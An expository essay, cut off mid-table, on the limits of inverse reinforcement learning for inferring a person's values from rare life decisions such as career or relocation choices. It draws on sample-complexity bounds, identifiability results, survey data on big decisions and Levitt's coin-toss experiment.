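# Learning human values from rare life decisions: too few examples, and what might replace them

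## Life decisions as evidence of what people value

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that aims to infer what people value from what they choose. It has worked well for everyday choices, such as which road to take. Decisions such as choosing a career, marrying or moving abroad are harder to learn from, because a person makes them a few times at most and the results take years to show. Much of the evidence on these decisions comes from economists, psychologists and philosophers, who have studied them with their own methods.

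A nurse is offered a job at a hospital in a distant city that pays a third more than her present one, but she turns it down and stays in the town where her parents live. An observer who knows only this can't tell why she refused. She may value living near her parents more than the extra pay, or she may rarely see them and hate big cities. Her husband may have been unable to find work there. She may even care about money more than anything else, but have heard that the hospital was about to cut staff. Seeing her answer thirty offers that varied in distance and pay would let the observer rule out many of these explanations, but she will probably get only two or three.

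### From choices to a reward function

Reward learning gives the observer's problem a standard form. At any moment the chooser is in some situation, or state (her job, her savings, where her family lives), and takes some action. A *reward function* gives each pair of state and action a number, written r(s, a), for how much the chooser values it. Since a choice made today also changes the situations of later years, the theory assumes that she cares about the whole stream of rewards and tries to make its expected total as large as possible:

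$$r(s_0,a_0)+\beta\, r(s_1,a_1)+\beta^2\, r(s_2,a_2)+\dots$$

Here β is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which she multiplies the value of a benefit once for each year of delay. If β is 0.95, a benefit ten years away counts for about 60% as much as the same benefit now.

Ordinary reinforcement learning finds the behaviour that earns the most reward under a known reward function. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) instead infers the reward function from behaviour, assuming that the behaviour roughly maximises it. IRL learns from *demonstrations*, which are recorded choices or sequences of choices. A complete sequence of situations and actions is a *trajectory*. A driver can provide a new trajectory with each drive from home to work, but a person's whole life is a single trajectory.

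*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner, 2015) follows the usual statement of the problem, in which the observer knows the possible states, the possible actions, and how likely each action is to lead to each new state, and lacks only the rewards. That is a fair assumption for a road network, but for the nurse it means assuming the observer knows a great deal, including the odds that she would have been happy in the city.

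People do not always take the option that looks best from outside, so the method needs a rule that leaves room for surprises. The most common is the *softmax choice rule*, under which better options are more likely but never certain:

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')/\sigma}}$$

Q(s, a) is the total value of an option, including what it leads to later, and σ sets how noisy the choices are. If staying is worth one unit more to the nurse than leaving, she stays with 73% probability when σ is 1, 88% when σ is 0.5, and 56%, barely above chance, when σ is 4. An observer therefore learns less from any one choice when choices are noisier.

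The same rule works for whole trajectories. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out a version in which the probability of a trajectory is the exponential of its total reward, divided by the sum of the same quantity over every trajectory that could have begun at the same point. An algorithm can compute that sum for routes on a road map, but for a life the observer has to imagine all the other lives the person could have led.

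The modeller usually writes the reward as a weighted sum of features, which for a route might be travel time, distance and road surface. The algorithm then finds the weights by trial and adjustment. It guesses a set of weights, calculates the average features of the trips they predict, and compares these with the average features of the trips people took. If real drivers use fewer unpaved roads than the model predicts, the algorithm lowers the weight on unpaved roads. It repeats this until the two averages agree. The observed average is reliable when it comes from millions of trips, but an "average" taken from one life is just that life, including whatever happened by chance.

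Economists use almost the same mathematics in *dynamic discrete choice models*, which they fit to the choices of many people among a few options. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and show that they derive the same softmax formula in different ways. Economists assume that the chooser always picks her best option, and that her choices look random only because the observer sees less of her situation than she does. Machine learning researchers often use the formula to allow for demonstrators who don't always choose the best option, an advantage that Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner stress. On the economists' reading, the nurse's refusal was right for her, perhaps for reasons involving her husband that are missing from the data. On the other reading, it may have been partly a mistake, and a system meant to serve her values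 should not copy it.

A further difficulty is that infinitely many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out. For example, a function that gives every option the same reward makes every choice a best choice. IRL algorithms therefore add a principle for choosing among the possible functions. The best known is maximum entropy, which Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008. It selects the most random of the probability distributions over trajectories that match the observed features. This yields a single answer, though not necessarily the right one.

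### What makes a decision big

Until recently, researchers had paid little attention to big life decisions as a class. Psychologists had asked people about turning points, but these include events nobody chooses, such as bereavements and wars, and usually leave out decisions not to act. *An investigation of big life decisions* (Camilleri, 2023) examines only choices. It defines a big life decision as a deliberate choice among at least two options, made by someone who knows that the result will matter a great deal, and often for a long time, to their own life or to other people's. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit had earlier proposed a narrower definition, which covers only decisions likely to transform the person who makes them.

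In a first study, 62 people described what makes a decision big, and Camilleri distilled ten elements from their answers. People rarely make such decisions, which have uncertain outcomes, take much consideration, and relate to personal morals or values. They also require a large investment of resources, rule out many other options, affect several areas of life and several people, have long-term consequences, and are hard to undo.

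A decision that people think about at length, sacrifice a lot for and connect with their morals should be better evidence of what they value than a choice of breakfast. But other elements of life decisions weaken that evidence. When outcomes are uncertain, the choice depends on people's forecasts as well as their values. When a couple decides together, the choice reflects both people. And because these decisions are rare, there are few examples to learn from.

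People may also not deliberate much over major life decisions. *How people make the most important decisions in their lives*, a preprint covering five studies in the UK, the US, India, Nigeria and Germany, reports that people mostly use simple strategies for such decisions, and that these strategies are associated with outcomes as satisfying as those of complex deliberation. This is a problem for IRL, which assumes that behaviour roughly maximises total reward. A person who follows a rule of thumb may well choose the option she values most, but if fully weighing the consequences would have led her to a different option, the algorithm will treat the rule as a value.

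### Ten decisions each

Camilleri's main study asked 658 people in the United States, aged 20 to 79, to describe the ten biggest decisions they had made. He recruited them online, with quotas for age and sex, and dropped those whose answers looked insincere. For each decision, they wrote down the options they had faced, the one they took and their age at the time. They then rated the decision on eleven scales, the last of which ran from 1 ("a very bad decision") to 5 ("a very good decision") in retrospect. They also chose a type for each decision from Camilleri's list, and he corrected obvious errors. This produced 6,580 decisions in eight named categories and a remainder.

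| Category | Average number among a person's ten | Average rating in retrospect (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Career | 1.95 | 4.27 |
| Family | 1.88 | 4.27 |
| Relationships | 1.82 | 3.92 |
| Education | 1.36 | 4.07 |
| Finances | 1.07 | 4.20 |
| Relocation | 0.90 | 4.09 |
| Self-development | 0.82 | 4.51 |
| Self-destruction | 0.16 | 2.71 |
| Other | 0.06 | 4.13 |

Camilleri asked everyone for ten decisions, so the averages in the middle column add up to ten, apart from rounding, and show only how people divide a fixed list. The career average, for example, doesn't mean that a life contains about two career decisions. Someone who had made twenty momentous decisions and someone who had made four would both have listed ten. The fixed total also weakens one of Camilleri's interpretations. He found that people who listed more decisions in some categories, such as career, listed fewer in others,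 such as family, and took this as a sign that one kind comes at the expense of the other. A ten-decision limit would produce some of that pattern by itself.

The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Number of Jobs, Labor Market Experience, Marital Status, and Health* (2025) draws on a survey of 9,964 Americans born between 1957 and 1964 and interviewed periodically since 1979. They held an average of 12.9 jobs between the ages of 18 and 58, including 5.6 between 18 and 24. Many of these jobs were probably not big decisions, since on average 61% of the jobs a worker began before 25 ended within a year. The average person must therefore make fewer than thirteen big job decisions in those forty years.

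Some of the decisions in Camilleri's collection would leave no trace in any record of behaviour. In 18.8% of the collection, the person had decided to keep things as they were. Of the 472 decisions about getting married, 83 were of this kind, usually decisions not to marry. A marriage register contains none of these, and an employment history would not contain the nurse's refusal. An observer who relies on such records therefore misses a non-random part of an already small sample.

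Participants rated 61.6% of their decisions very good and another 14.3% slightly good, and gave the remaining 24.0% no positive rating. There are several reasons to discount these ratings as evidence of which choices served the chooser's values and which were mistakes. People recall good events more readily than bad ones, and the pain of a bad event tends to fade. They also grow fonder of an option after choosing it, particularly when the choice was hard. Camilleri also concedes that he could not easily keep people from judging a decision by its outcome. A nurse who stayed and then met her husband will call staying a very good decision, whatever she was considering at the time. People also rate their choice without having tried the other option.

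All the participants lived in the United States and used the internet, and Camilleri expects that they under-reported decisions they found embarrassing. These limits do not much change the basic point that people make only one or two of their most important choices in each category, spread over decades.

### The case where choices are plentiful

Driving decisions, by contrast, are recorded in very large numbers. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a reward function to 110 million trips that users of Google's navigation service made over two weeks. The model's states are about 200 million road segments, and its actions are turns. The largest version had 360 million parameters, nearly all of them separate rewards for individual segments.

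That makes more than three parameters for every trip. The method still works because each trip contains many choices, one at every junction, and because many drivers pass the same places. It also adds a penalty that keeps each segment's own parameter near zero unless the trip data support a different value. Barnes and colleagues measured how often the recommended route exactly matched the driver's own. A baseline with hand-tuned penalties matched about 43% of car trips worldwide, and the learned reward function matched about 50%. They report a relative gain of 15.9% for cars, and 24.1% for mopeds and scooters in the smaller set of cities where they had such data. As of August 2026, Rawat and Rust knew of no larger published use of IRL in the real world.

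An example from Nottingham shows how such abundant data can correct an observer's error. The map data wrongly marked one road as private because it had a gate, which never closes, so a router would have sent people on a long, narrow detour. Drivers kept using the road, and the model learned to give it a large positive reward that cancelled the error. That reward corrects the observer's picture of the options rather than measuring how much anyone likes the road. An observer of the nurse can make the same sort of mistake by not knowing about the coming staff cuts. With only one refusal to work from and no later choices to expose the error, the observer will mistake it for one of her values.

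The comparison needs correcting because the 110 million trips came from a great many people, and the model learned separate preferences for each region, not for each driver. Barnes and colleagues leave personalisation to later work. They recovered how travellers in a given area, taken together, trade time against distance or road type. A fair comparison would pool the life decisions of thousands of people in the same way, and economists have such data. But the pooled result may not reveal much about this nurse, since people probably differ more over marriage and work than over unpaved roads.

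We need to find out whether the few big decisions in a single life are enough to show what that person values, and whether anything can stand in for the missing decisions. Possible substitutes are the choices of similar people, answers to hypothetical questions, the reasoning and advice that people write down, memoirs, and the answers of a language model made to imitate a particular person.

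## How much a handful of choices can reveal

Information theory measures in bits how much an observation reduces uncertainty. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. An observer with three equally likely explanations of a decision needs log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits to identify the right one. The same scale can measure how much an observer learns from one refusal like the nurse's, and how much they could learn from ten such decisions.

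### What one choice is worth

Suppose someone is deciding whether to stay near family or move for a job. The observer starts with three equally likely hypotheses: staying is worth 1 unit more to this person than moving, the same, or 1 unit less. Under the softmax rule with σ = 1, the probability that the person stays is 73% if the first hypothesis is true, 50% if the second is and 27% if the third is.

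After the person stays, the observer uses Bayes' rule to multiply each hypothesis's starting probability by the chance of staying under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to one. The three probabilities become about 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18. The observer's uncertainty falls from 1.58 bits to 1.48, a gain of about 0.11 bits of information. If the person had moved, the probabilities would have been in reverse order and the gain would have been the same.

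Ten choices of this kind can give at most ten times as much information, about 1.1 bits. The average over every possible run of ten choices is lower, about 0.66 bits, because later choices partly repeat what earlier ones showed. That is less than half of what the observer lacked. If the person stays seven times out of ten, the probabilities are 0.68, 0.31 and 0.01. The observer can almost rule out a preference for moving, but still can't be confident that the person prefers to stay.

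Choices reveal more when the hypotheses differ more. If the hypotheses are that staying is worth 3 units more, the same, or 3 units less, a single choice gives about 0.48 bits. Larger differences can't raise this above two thirds of a bit, because someone who values the two options equally will still choose at random.

How much a life decision reveals about a person's values depends on how far apart the options are in value compared with the noise in the choice, not on how much is at stake. Two job offers can each change a person's life and still be so close in value that the choice between them is nearly random. People may agonise over a decision because the gap is small.

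A choice between two options gives at most one bit of information, so ten choices give at most ten bits. Suppose the observer wants to place a person's weights on ten values, such as money, family and independence, at one of four levels each. That takes two bits per weight, or 20 in all. There are 1,048,576 possible combinations of weights but only 1,024 possible records of ten binary choices. If all the combinations were equally likely, even the best possible method would identify the right one less than once in a thousand attempts. The observer would need at least 188 choices to collect 20 bits at 0.11 bits per choice, and at least 42 at 0.48 bits per choice.

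The calculation is too pessimistic in some respects. A choice among four options can provide up to two bits of information. An observer who knows what people generally value can also rule out many combinations of weights from the start, which is why it helps to borrow data from other people. An adviser helping with one job offer may need to know only how the person trades pay against distance, not the other weights.

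### Choosing what to ask

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this kind of accounting to derive a guarantee for softmax choosers. Their algorithm calculates which situation's demonstration would reduce its uncertainty most, and asks about that one next. Until its policy is reliable, each demonstration is expected to reduce that uncertainty by at least some minimum amount. The expected number of demonstrations needed is therefore at most the initial uncertainty divided by that minimum.

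The algorithm has to select informative choices, which are not always the hardest to predict. An earlier method collected demonstrations wherever the chooser's next action was most uncertain. Bajgar and colleagues tested it on a grid containing a "jail", a square with no exit where every action is equally good. The chooser acts at random there, so the method kept collecting demonstrations from the jail and learned nothing useful. Their own two methods found the best policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs.

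That grid had only three unknown rewards. On a ten-by-ten grid with a separate random reward in each square, the most successful method reached a reliable policy after about 50 demonstrations of a single action each. The chooser in that test made few mistakes, and the algorithm picked every question. Someone observing a person's life can't pick the situations that person faces. The nurse gets whatever job offers happen to arrive, and some will be so good or so bad that almost anyone would respond the same way.

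### How many trajectories a learner needs

The first general bound on the number of demonstrations came from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They treat the reward as a weighted sum of k features, each between 0 and 1, with unknown weights whose sizes add up to at most 1. Their learner tries to do nearly as well as the demonstrator, judged by the demonstrator's own reward function. With probability at least 1 − δ, it falls short by no more than ε if the number of trajectories n satisfies

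$$n \ge \frac{2k}{\big(\varepsilon(1-\beta)\big)^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

where β is the discount factor. The learner has to estimate the demonstrator's average total of each feature. The error in such an average shrinks as one over the square root of n, so halving ε takes four times as many trajectories. The logarithm appears because all k averages have to be accurate at once.

With ten features and a discount factor of 0.95, the formula gives just under 12,000 trajectories as enough for the learner to fall short, with 95% probability, by no more than a tenth of the largest possible total reward. If each trajectory is a whole life, that would mean watching the same person live almost 12,000 times. Fewer might do in practice, since the formula gives a number that is enough in any environment.

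Even 12,000 trajectories would not guarantee that the learner knows what the demonstrator values. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm matches the demonstrator's average features, and any behaviour that does so earns the same reward, whatever weights the demonstrator gives those features. The learner can therefore succeed without finding those weights. This is enough for a system that will keep acting in the same environment, but not for advising the nurse about a kind of offer she has never had, because that advice depends on the weights.

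In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that the squared error in the estimated weights falls in proportion to 1/n, so the error itself falls as 1/√n. They also prove a matching lower bound, apart from logarithmic factors, for a softmax chooser whose actions have predictable results. In that case, no method can make the squared error smaller than roughly σd/n, where σ reflects the noise in the choices and d is the number of weights, even if the observer already knows approximately where the weights lie. Noisier choices and longer lists of values therefore make the task harder for any algorithm.

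The square-root rule is slow. Suppose staying really is worth 1 unit more to someone than moving, and σ is 1. After n independent choices, the standard error of the observer's estimate is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\times 0.73\times 0.27}}$$

With ten choices, the standard error is about 0.7, so an observer whose estimate is 1 can't rule out a true value of zero. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 510 choices.

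Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour count an error in a weight according to how strongly that weight affects behaviour. If changing a weight would not change the person's choices, no number of trajectories will determine it. Their bounds also apply only once n, the number of trajectories, is large enough, and a single life is n = 1. The results therefore describe how quickly evidence accumulates across trajectories, but do not estimate how wrong a guess based on one life will be.

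### When long trajectories cost more

These bounds count trajectories, but a trajectory may contain one decision or thousands. The number of decisions is its *horizon*, H. Researchers long believed that imitation requires more trajectories when the horizon is long, because a learner copying a demonstrator occasionally errs and ends up in situations the demonstrator never faced, where it is likely to make more errors. When every decision can earn a reward, the standard analysis implied that the number of trajectories needed grows with the square of H.

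Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that much of this cost is avoidable. They study behaviour cloning, in which the learner predicts the demonstrator's choices directly and never infers a reward function. Their learner considers a set of candidate rules for choosing and picks the one that gave the highest probability to the choices it saw. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the learner's expected reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

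$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2N/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. R is the largest total reward a trajectory can earn and N is the number of candidate rules.

H does not appear in the formula, but it can affect the result through R or N. A longer horizon does not change the result if the possible total reward stays the same and one rule covers every decision. Suppose the observer considers four rules for how a person weighs family against pay. If the person follows the same rule for life, N is 4. If the person may follow any of the four in each of ten periods, N is 4 to the power of 10, and its logarithm is ten times as large.

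Noise changes the result again. The table shows how the number of trajectories needed for a given accuracy grows with H in Foster and colleagues' bounds.

| | Consistent chooser, one rule throughout | Consistent chooser, separate rule for each decision | Noisy chooser, one rule throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible total reward stays fixed | No growth | In proportion to H | No growth |
| Possible total reward grows with H | In proportion to H | In proportion to H² | In proportion to H² |

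When each year of a life adds its own rewards, which row applies depends on the error the observer will accept. The lower row applies if the observer wants the total right to within a fixed amount, and the upper row applies if the error can grow in proportion to the total.

A noisy chooser requires more demonstrations for the same gain in accuracy, even where the table shows no growth with H. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) compare the known bounds in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*. With a consistent chooser, the number of demonstrations grows as 1/ε. With a noisy one, it grows as 1/ε², multiplied by the variance of the total reward that the chooser's behaviour earns. Making the shortfall ε ten times smaller therefore takes ten times as many demonstrations from a consistent chooser and a hundred times as many from a noisy one. Li and colleagues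 also prove that letting the learner practise in the environment does not remove this requirement. The learner can find out how the environment responds by practising, but it can get information about the reward only from the demonstrations.

The H² in the last column of the table shrinks to H if no single action can change the total reward by much. That assumption is reasonable for a wrong turn on the way to work, which adds a few minutes, but poor for big life decisions, which are often hard to undo.

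### When the noise is a mistake

All these results measure the learner against the demonstrator as she behaves, including any noise. That is the right standard under the economists' reading of the softmax rule. But if some of the noise consists of mistakes, the learner should try to do as well as the demonstrator would have done without them.

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, analyse that harder goal. In their model, the demonstrator follows a good rule at each step with probability 1 − η, and otherwise takes an action from some source of noise. A learner that has only recorded trajectories may need a number that grows as

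$$(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$$

If one decision in ten is a mistake, the requirement grows by a factor of about 3.5 for trajectories of ten decisions, 29 for thirty and 46,000 for a hundred. The growth becomes severe once a typical trajectory contains more than about one mistake. These are worst cases, and the increase will be smaller in some environments. But they hold even when the learner knows exactly how often mistakes occur and what they look like, which nobody knows about a real person's decisions.

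The learner needs far fewer rounds if it can ask the demonstrator what she would do in the situations it gets into. The number of rounds then grows with at most the square of H. Sriraman and colleagues illustrated the difference by training small language models to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate steps. Their teacher had a 20% error rate. The model trained on recordings learned nothing, even after more than a million examples. Two existing methods that could query the teacher also failed, while two versions of the researchers' own querying method reached perfect accuracy. The test was harsh because all the teacher's output after its first error was random, whereas a bad career decision may shape later ones but rarely makes them meaningless.

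### Whether one life is more than one data point

One could object that a life should not count as a single example. The nurse makes thousands of smaller choices, such as whether to take an extra shift, how often to visit her parents and what to spend on holidays. A life contains far more choices than any road trip in the Google Maps data.

The bits calculation gives this reply some support. If each small choice carried only a hundredth of a bit, 2,000 of them could in principle supply the 20 bits that ten big decisions can't. Bajgar and colleagues also point out that a trajectory is at least as informative as a single choice observed in any of the situations it passes through. Working extra shifts means trading time for money, and visiting parents means giving up other uses of a weekend. If the person weighs money, time and family the same way when deciding about the distant hospital, the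 small choices are evidence about that decision.

But Foster and colleagues note that longer trajectories do not in general reduce a learner's error, even though each contains more information, because the choices within a trajectory depend on one another. They construct a case with only two situations, two actions and two candidate rules in which, with up to one unit of reward per step, no method can make the shortfall smaller than a constant times H/n. Recording more choices does not help if the person never reaches a situation in which the candidate rules predict different behaviour.

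Big decisions can keep people out of such situations. Because the nurse stayed, her parents live ten minutes away, and a Sunday visit takes only a short walk and a free afternoon. Five hundred visits show that she values seeing them at least as much as the walk and the afternoon, but not whether she values it more than a third of her salary. She faced that choice only when she got the original offer, and she made all the later small choices under the conditions that staying created.

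Choices made in the same circumstances can also share the same hidden cause. In the example with three hypotheses, suppose her husband's work also adds 1, 0 or −1 to the value of staying, with equal probability, and the observer doesn't know which. If his work never changes, an unlimited number of her choices would reveal the sum of the two influences exactly, but on average the sum gives only about 0.61 of the 1.58 bits the observer lacks about how much she values being near her family. If her husband changed jobs, the observer could learn more from a few choices made afterwards than from any number of additional choices made before the change.

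The reply also holds only if one rule governs small and large choices alike. In Foster and colleagues' experiments, the rule for controlling a simulated walking figure or playing an Atari game stayed much the same however long the recordings ran, and longer recordings didn't increase the learner's error. In a task that involved closing brackets in the right order, longer sequences required a more complex rule, and the learner's error grew. The choices of a person who shops out of habit but consults her family about marriage may resemble the bracket task more than the game. These experiments used trained neural networks as demonstrators, so they can't settle how far people's everyday choices predict their big ones.

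On this theory, the most useful small choices are those that involve the same values as the big decisions and are made under varying conditions. If the nurse had once worked two hundred miles away for a year and driven home every other weekend, those 26 trips would be better evidence of how the nurse would respond to the hospital's offer than the five hundred Sunday visits.

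## Why values, forecasts and patience are hard to separate

Seeing more of the nurse's choices would help an observer only up to a point. A decision about the future depends on what a person values, what she expects to happen, and how heavily she weighs later years against the present. A difference in one of these can have exactly the same effect on her choices as a difference in another.

### One refusal, several explanations

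Consider a career that costs a student 10 units a year for ten years, in fees, lost pay and long hours, and then pays 15 a year for twenty years. With a discount factor of β, the career is worth

$$-10\,(1+\beta+\dots+\beta^{9})+15\,(\beta^{10}+\dots+\beta^{29})$$

If the discount factor β is 0.95, the costs come to about 80 and the gains to about 115, so the career is worth +35. If β is 0.90, the costs come to about 65 and the gains to 46, so the career is worth −19. The career breaks even when β is about 0.925.

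Suppose the student turns the career down. She may be impatient, with a discount factor below 0.925. She may have a discount factor of 0.95 but dislike the work itself by more than 35 units in total, or about 2.2 a year over the thirty years. She may be just as patient and not mind the work, but expect the later gain to be less than about 10.4 a year. Or she may expect the full 15 if all goes well, but think she has less than a 70% chance of getting it after bearing the costs.

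A student can refuse even if she has each of these traits only mildly. If her discount factor is 0.94, she expects to gain 13 a year, and she dislikes the work by half a unit a year, the career is worth about −1 to her, so she would refuse.

Two more offers could distinguish between the simple explanations. The first would let the student do the same work without training and be 2 units a year better off from the first day. She would accept it if she had refused the career out of impatience or pessimism about the later gain, but not if she disliked the work. The second would guarantee her 15 a year after training, which would change her mind only if she had been pessimistic. Few students get both offers, and a student who has already started another career may get neither.

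### What unlimited choices leave open

Suppose an observer could watch the same person face every situation as many times as necessary. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that even this would not single out one reward function. They assume that the person follows the softmax rule and that the observer already knows her discount factor, the noise in her choices and the odds of every outcome. The observer also knows her *policy*, which is the probability that she takes each action in each situation. The reward functions that fit the policy are then all those of the form

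$$r(s,a)=\sigma\ln\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\beta\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

Here π(a | s) is the policy, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and v(s) is the total value of being in state s and of everything that follows. The observer can choose any number for v(s) in each state, and the resulting reward function will produce the same behaviour.

Behaviour alone can't determine the rewards because it provides fewer independent numbers than there are rewards to find. With n states and k possible actions in each, there are nk rewards. The choice probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the observer gets only k − 1 independent numbers per state. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one per state. A model with 50 situations and three options in each has 150 unknown rewards, and even a perfect record of behaviour leaves 50 numbers undetermined.

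Suppose a medical student has a discount factor of 0.95. The observer adds 1 unit to the reward of her first year as a doctor and subtracts 0.95 from the reward of completing the year of training that leads to it. During that year of training, she discounts the later unit to 0.95, so the two changes cancel and she behaves exactly as before. By repeating this for other years, the observer can show that her choices fit both enjoyable training followed by dull work and miserable training followed by fulfilling work.

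An observer who only wanted to predict what she does under present conditions would not need to know which story is true. But the two stories would lead to different predictions if the medical school offered to let her skip the last year of training. Economists often face this problem when a government considers an unprecedented policy. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that researchers can't tell directly from past data what a lower tax would do. Researchers therefore estimated what Danish car owners value and used those estimates to simulate other tax rates. Such a simulation can go wrong if the estimated rewards merely reproduce behaviour under the old tax.

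Many IRL methods get a unique answer by making an unstated assumption about v(s). Cao and colleagues point out that common maximum entropy methods in effect give v(s) the same value in every state, which treats the demonstrator as if she cared only about immediate rewards. Someone applying such a method to the medical student could conclude that she enjoys exams and night shifts, when she only puts up with them to become a doctor.

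Cao and colleagues also show that the observer can recover the rewards, apart from an added constant, by observing decisions based on the same reward function under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. One person rarely provides either, so in practice this means comparing several people who share the same values. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) shows when this works. An observer of one person can instead assume a simpler reward function, such as one that depends only on a few features like pay, hours and distance from family. The answer then depends on choosing the right features.

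All this assumes that the observer knows the discount factor. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, showed that choices generally do not reveal it either. If economists assume a discount factor, a distribution for the influences they can't see, and a reward for one reference option, they can calculate the other rewards. A different discount factor gives different rewards that fit the data equally well.

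To estimate patience itself, economists need something that changes later payoffs but not present ones, such as an announcement that doctors will earn more starting in ten years. A student with a discount factor of 0.95 counts a unit of pay in ten years as 0.60 today, while one with a factor of 0.90 counts it as 0.35, so the announcement should attract the more patient student more. But this works only if the students believe the announcement.

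### Asking people what they expect

An observer can also ask people what they expect. The economist Charles Manski argued for this in *Measuring Expectations* (2004). Economists had usually assumed that people forecast the results of their choices correctly, or at least in a way the economist could specify. If that assumption is wrong, the estimate of what people value can be wrong too. Suppose an economist knows that the career in the example pays 15 a year, and assumes that a patient student who refused it knew this too. The economist will conclude that she dislikes the work by more than 35 units, but she may have had nothing against the work and expected only 10 a year.

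Manski recommended asking people for probabilities, such as the percentage chance of earning more than a given amount at age 40. In the surveys he reviewed, most people were willing to answer such questions and gave broadly sensible answers. Some answers are hard to interpret because people round their numbers and may say "50%" when they don't know.

If the student says she expected 15 a year and was almost certain of getting it, the observer can rule out pessimism about the pay, but not impatience or dislike of the work. If she expected 9, pessimism alone is enough to explain her refusal, but she may also have been impatient.

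Expectations and values are often related, which makes such answers harder to use. In *Determinants of College Major Choice* (2015), Wiswall and Zafar asked students at New York University what they expected to earn with different majors and how likely they were to choose each one. They then told the students what graduates with those majors earned and asked the questions again. Many students had been badly wrong about these earnings, and they changed their expectations for themselves in response.

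The researchers compared each student's answers before and after she received the new information. Her tastes stayed roughly the same while her forecasts changed, so any change in her plans showed how much she cared about earnings. They found that earnings mattered, but tastes mattered more. Simply comparing students with one another would have greatly exaggerated the importance of earnings, because students tend to expect high earnings in the majors they already like. An observer who asks each student only once can make the same mistake.

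The method requires people who have not yet decided. If someone asks the nurse today what she expected of the city hospital five years ago, her answer may reflect how things turned out more than what she expected at the time. The students also reported what they planned to do, and some of them will not have done it.

### Separating values from mistakes

The explanations so far assume that the student chose well, given her values, expectations and patience. People also make mistakes, and the softmax rule allows only for random ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether an observer could learn both a person's values and her errors from her behaviour. They use the word *planner* for whatever turns her reward function into behaviour, including all her biases. The observer has to infer both the planner and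 the reward function from the behaviour alone.

If the planner is unrestricted, any reward function can fit the nurse's behaviour. She may value nothing and have a planner that makes her act as she does anyway. She may attach a reward of 1 to whatever she does in each situation and choose perfectly, or attach a reward of −1 to it and always pick the worst option. Any sensible explanation of her behaviour also has an opposite that fits equally well. If a nurse would stay in her home town because she values her family and usually chooses well, she would also stay if she wanted to get away from them and made the opposite of every good choice.

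Cao and colleagues' problem goes away if the observer sees the person in enough different environments, but this one may not, because the mirror-image planner reverses every choice wherever the nurse is. A system that acts on the wrong explanation can also do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, if any reward function is possible, then whatever a system does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

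When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this standard, the absurd explanations are among the simplest, because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour. The mirror-image explanation is barely longer than the sensible one, since it only adds minus signs to the planner and the rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is long, because it has to specify every bias in detail. For example, an irrelevant number can change the price people will pay for chocolate more than the price they will pay for wine, and the program would have to include that difference.

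One reply is that the nurse's behaviour comes from a real brain with its own aims and habits, so the shortest description of her behaviour may include them. The sensible explanation would then be about as short as any other. But its mirror image would still be almost as short, so simplicity wouldn't pick out the sensible explanation.

Another reply is that the same argument would rule out progress in physics, since the history of the universe can also be divided into absurd laws and absurd starting conditions, yet physicists make progress. But physicists mainly need correct predictions, and any division that gives them will do. A system meant to help the nurse needs to know which of her choices were mistakes, and two explanations can agree on everything she will do while disagreeing about which choices are mistakes.

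Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that people judge each other's aims and errors all the time and often agree. They conclude that people share some *normative assumptions*, which don't come from observing behaviour, and that a machine will need some too. Even a weak assumption can rule out a lot. For example, assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the mirror-image nurse.

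Some researchers make stronger assumptions by specifying which errors to look for. Armstrong and Mindermann describe how Evans and colleagues infer preferences together with particular biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead. This approach needs a correct list of biases and enough choices to estimate each one. With only a few choices per person, the assumptions will largely determine the answer.

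### Letting a coin decide

An observer could correct for people's mistakes more easily if people tended to err in the same direction on big decisions. The economist Steven Levitt tested this by letting undecided people use a coin toss to help them choose. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) reports the results of 22,511 tosses made on a website he opened in January 2013. For most questions, heads meant making a change and tails meant keeping things as they were. The most popular of the important questions were whether to quit a job (2,186 tosses), break up with a partner (1,686) and go back to school (1,203). Levitt surveyed participants two and six months later.

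People who choose to make a change differ from those who don't, so comparing their happiness does not show what the change did. The coin solves this because chance alone decided who got heads. Levitt took the difference in average happiness between the heads and tails groups and divided it by the difference in the share of each group that made a change. If the coin affected happiness only through the decision, the result is the average effect of the change on the people whose decision the coin swayed. The table gives his results for important decisions.

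| | After two months | After six months |
|---|---|---|
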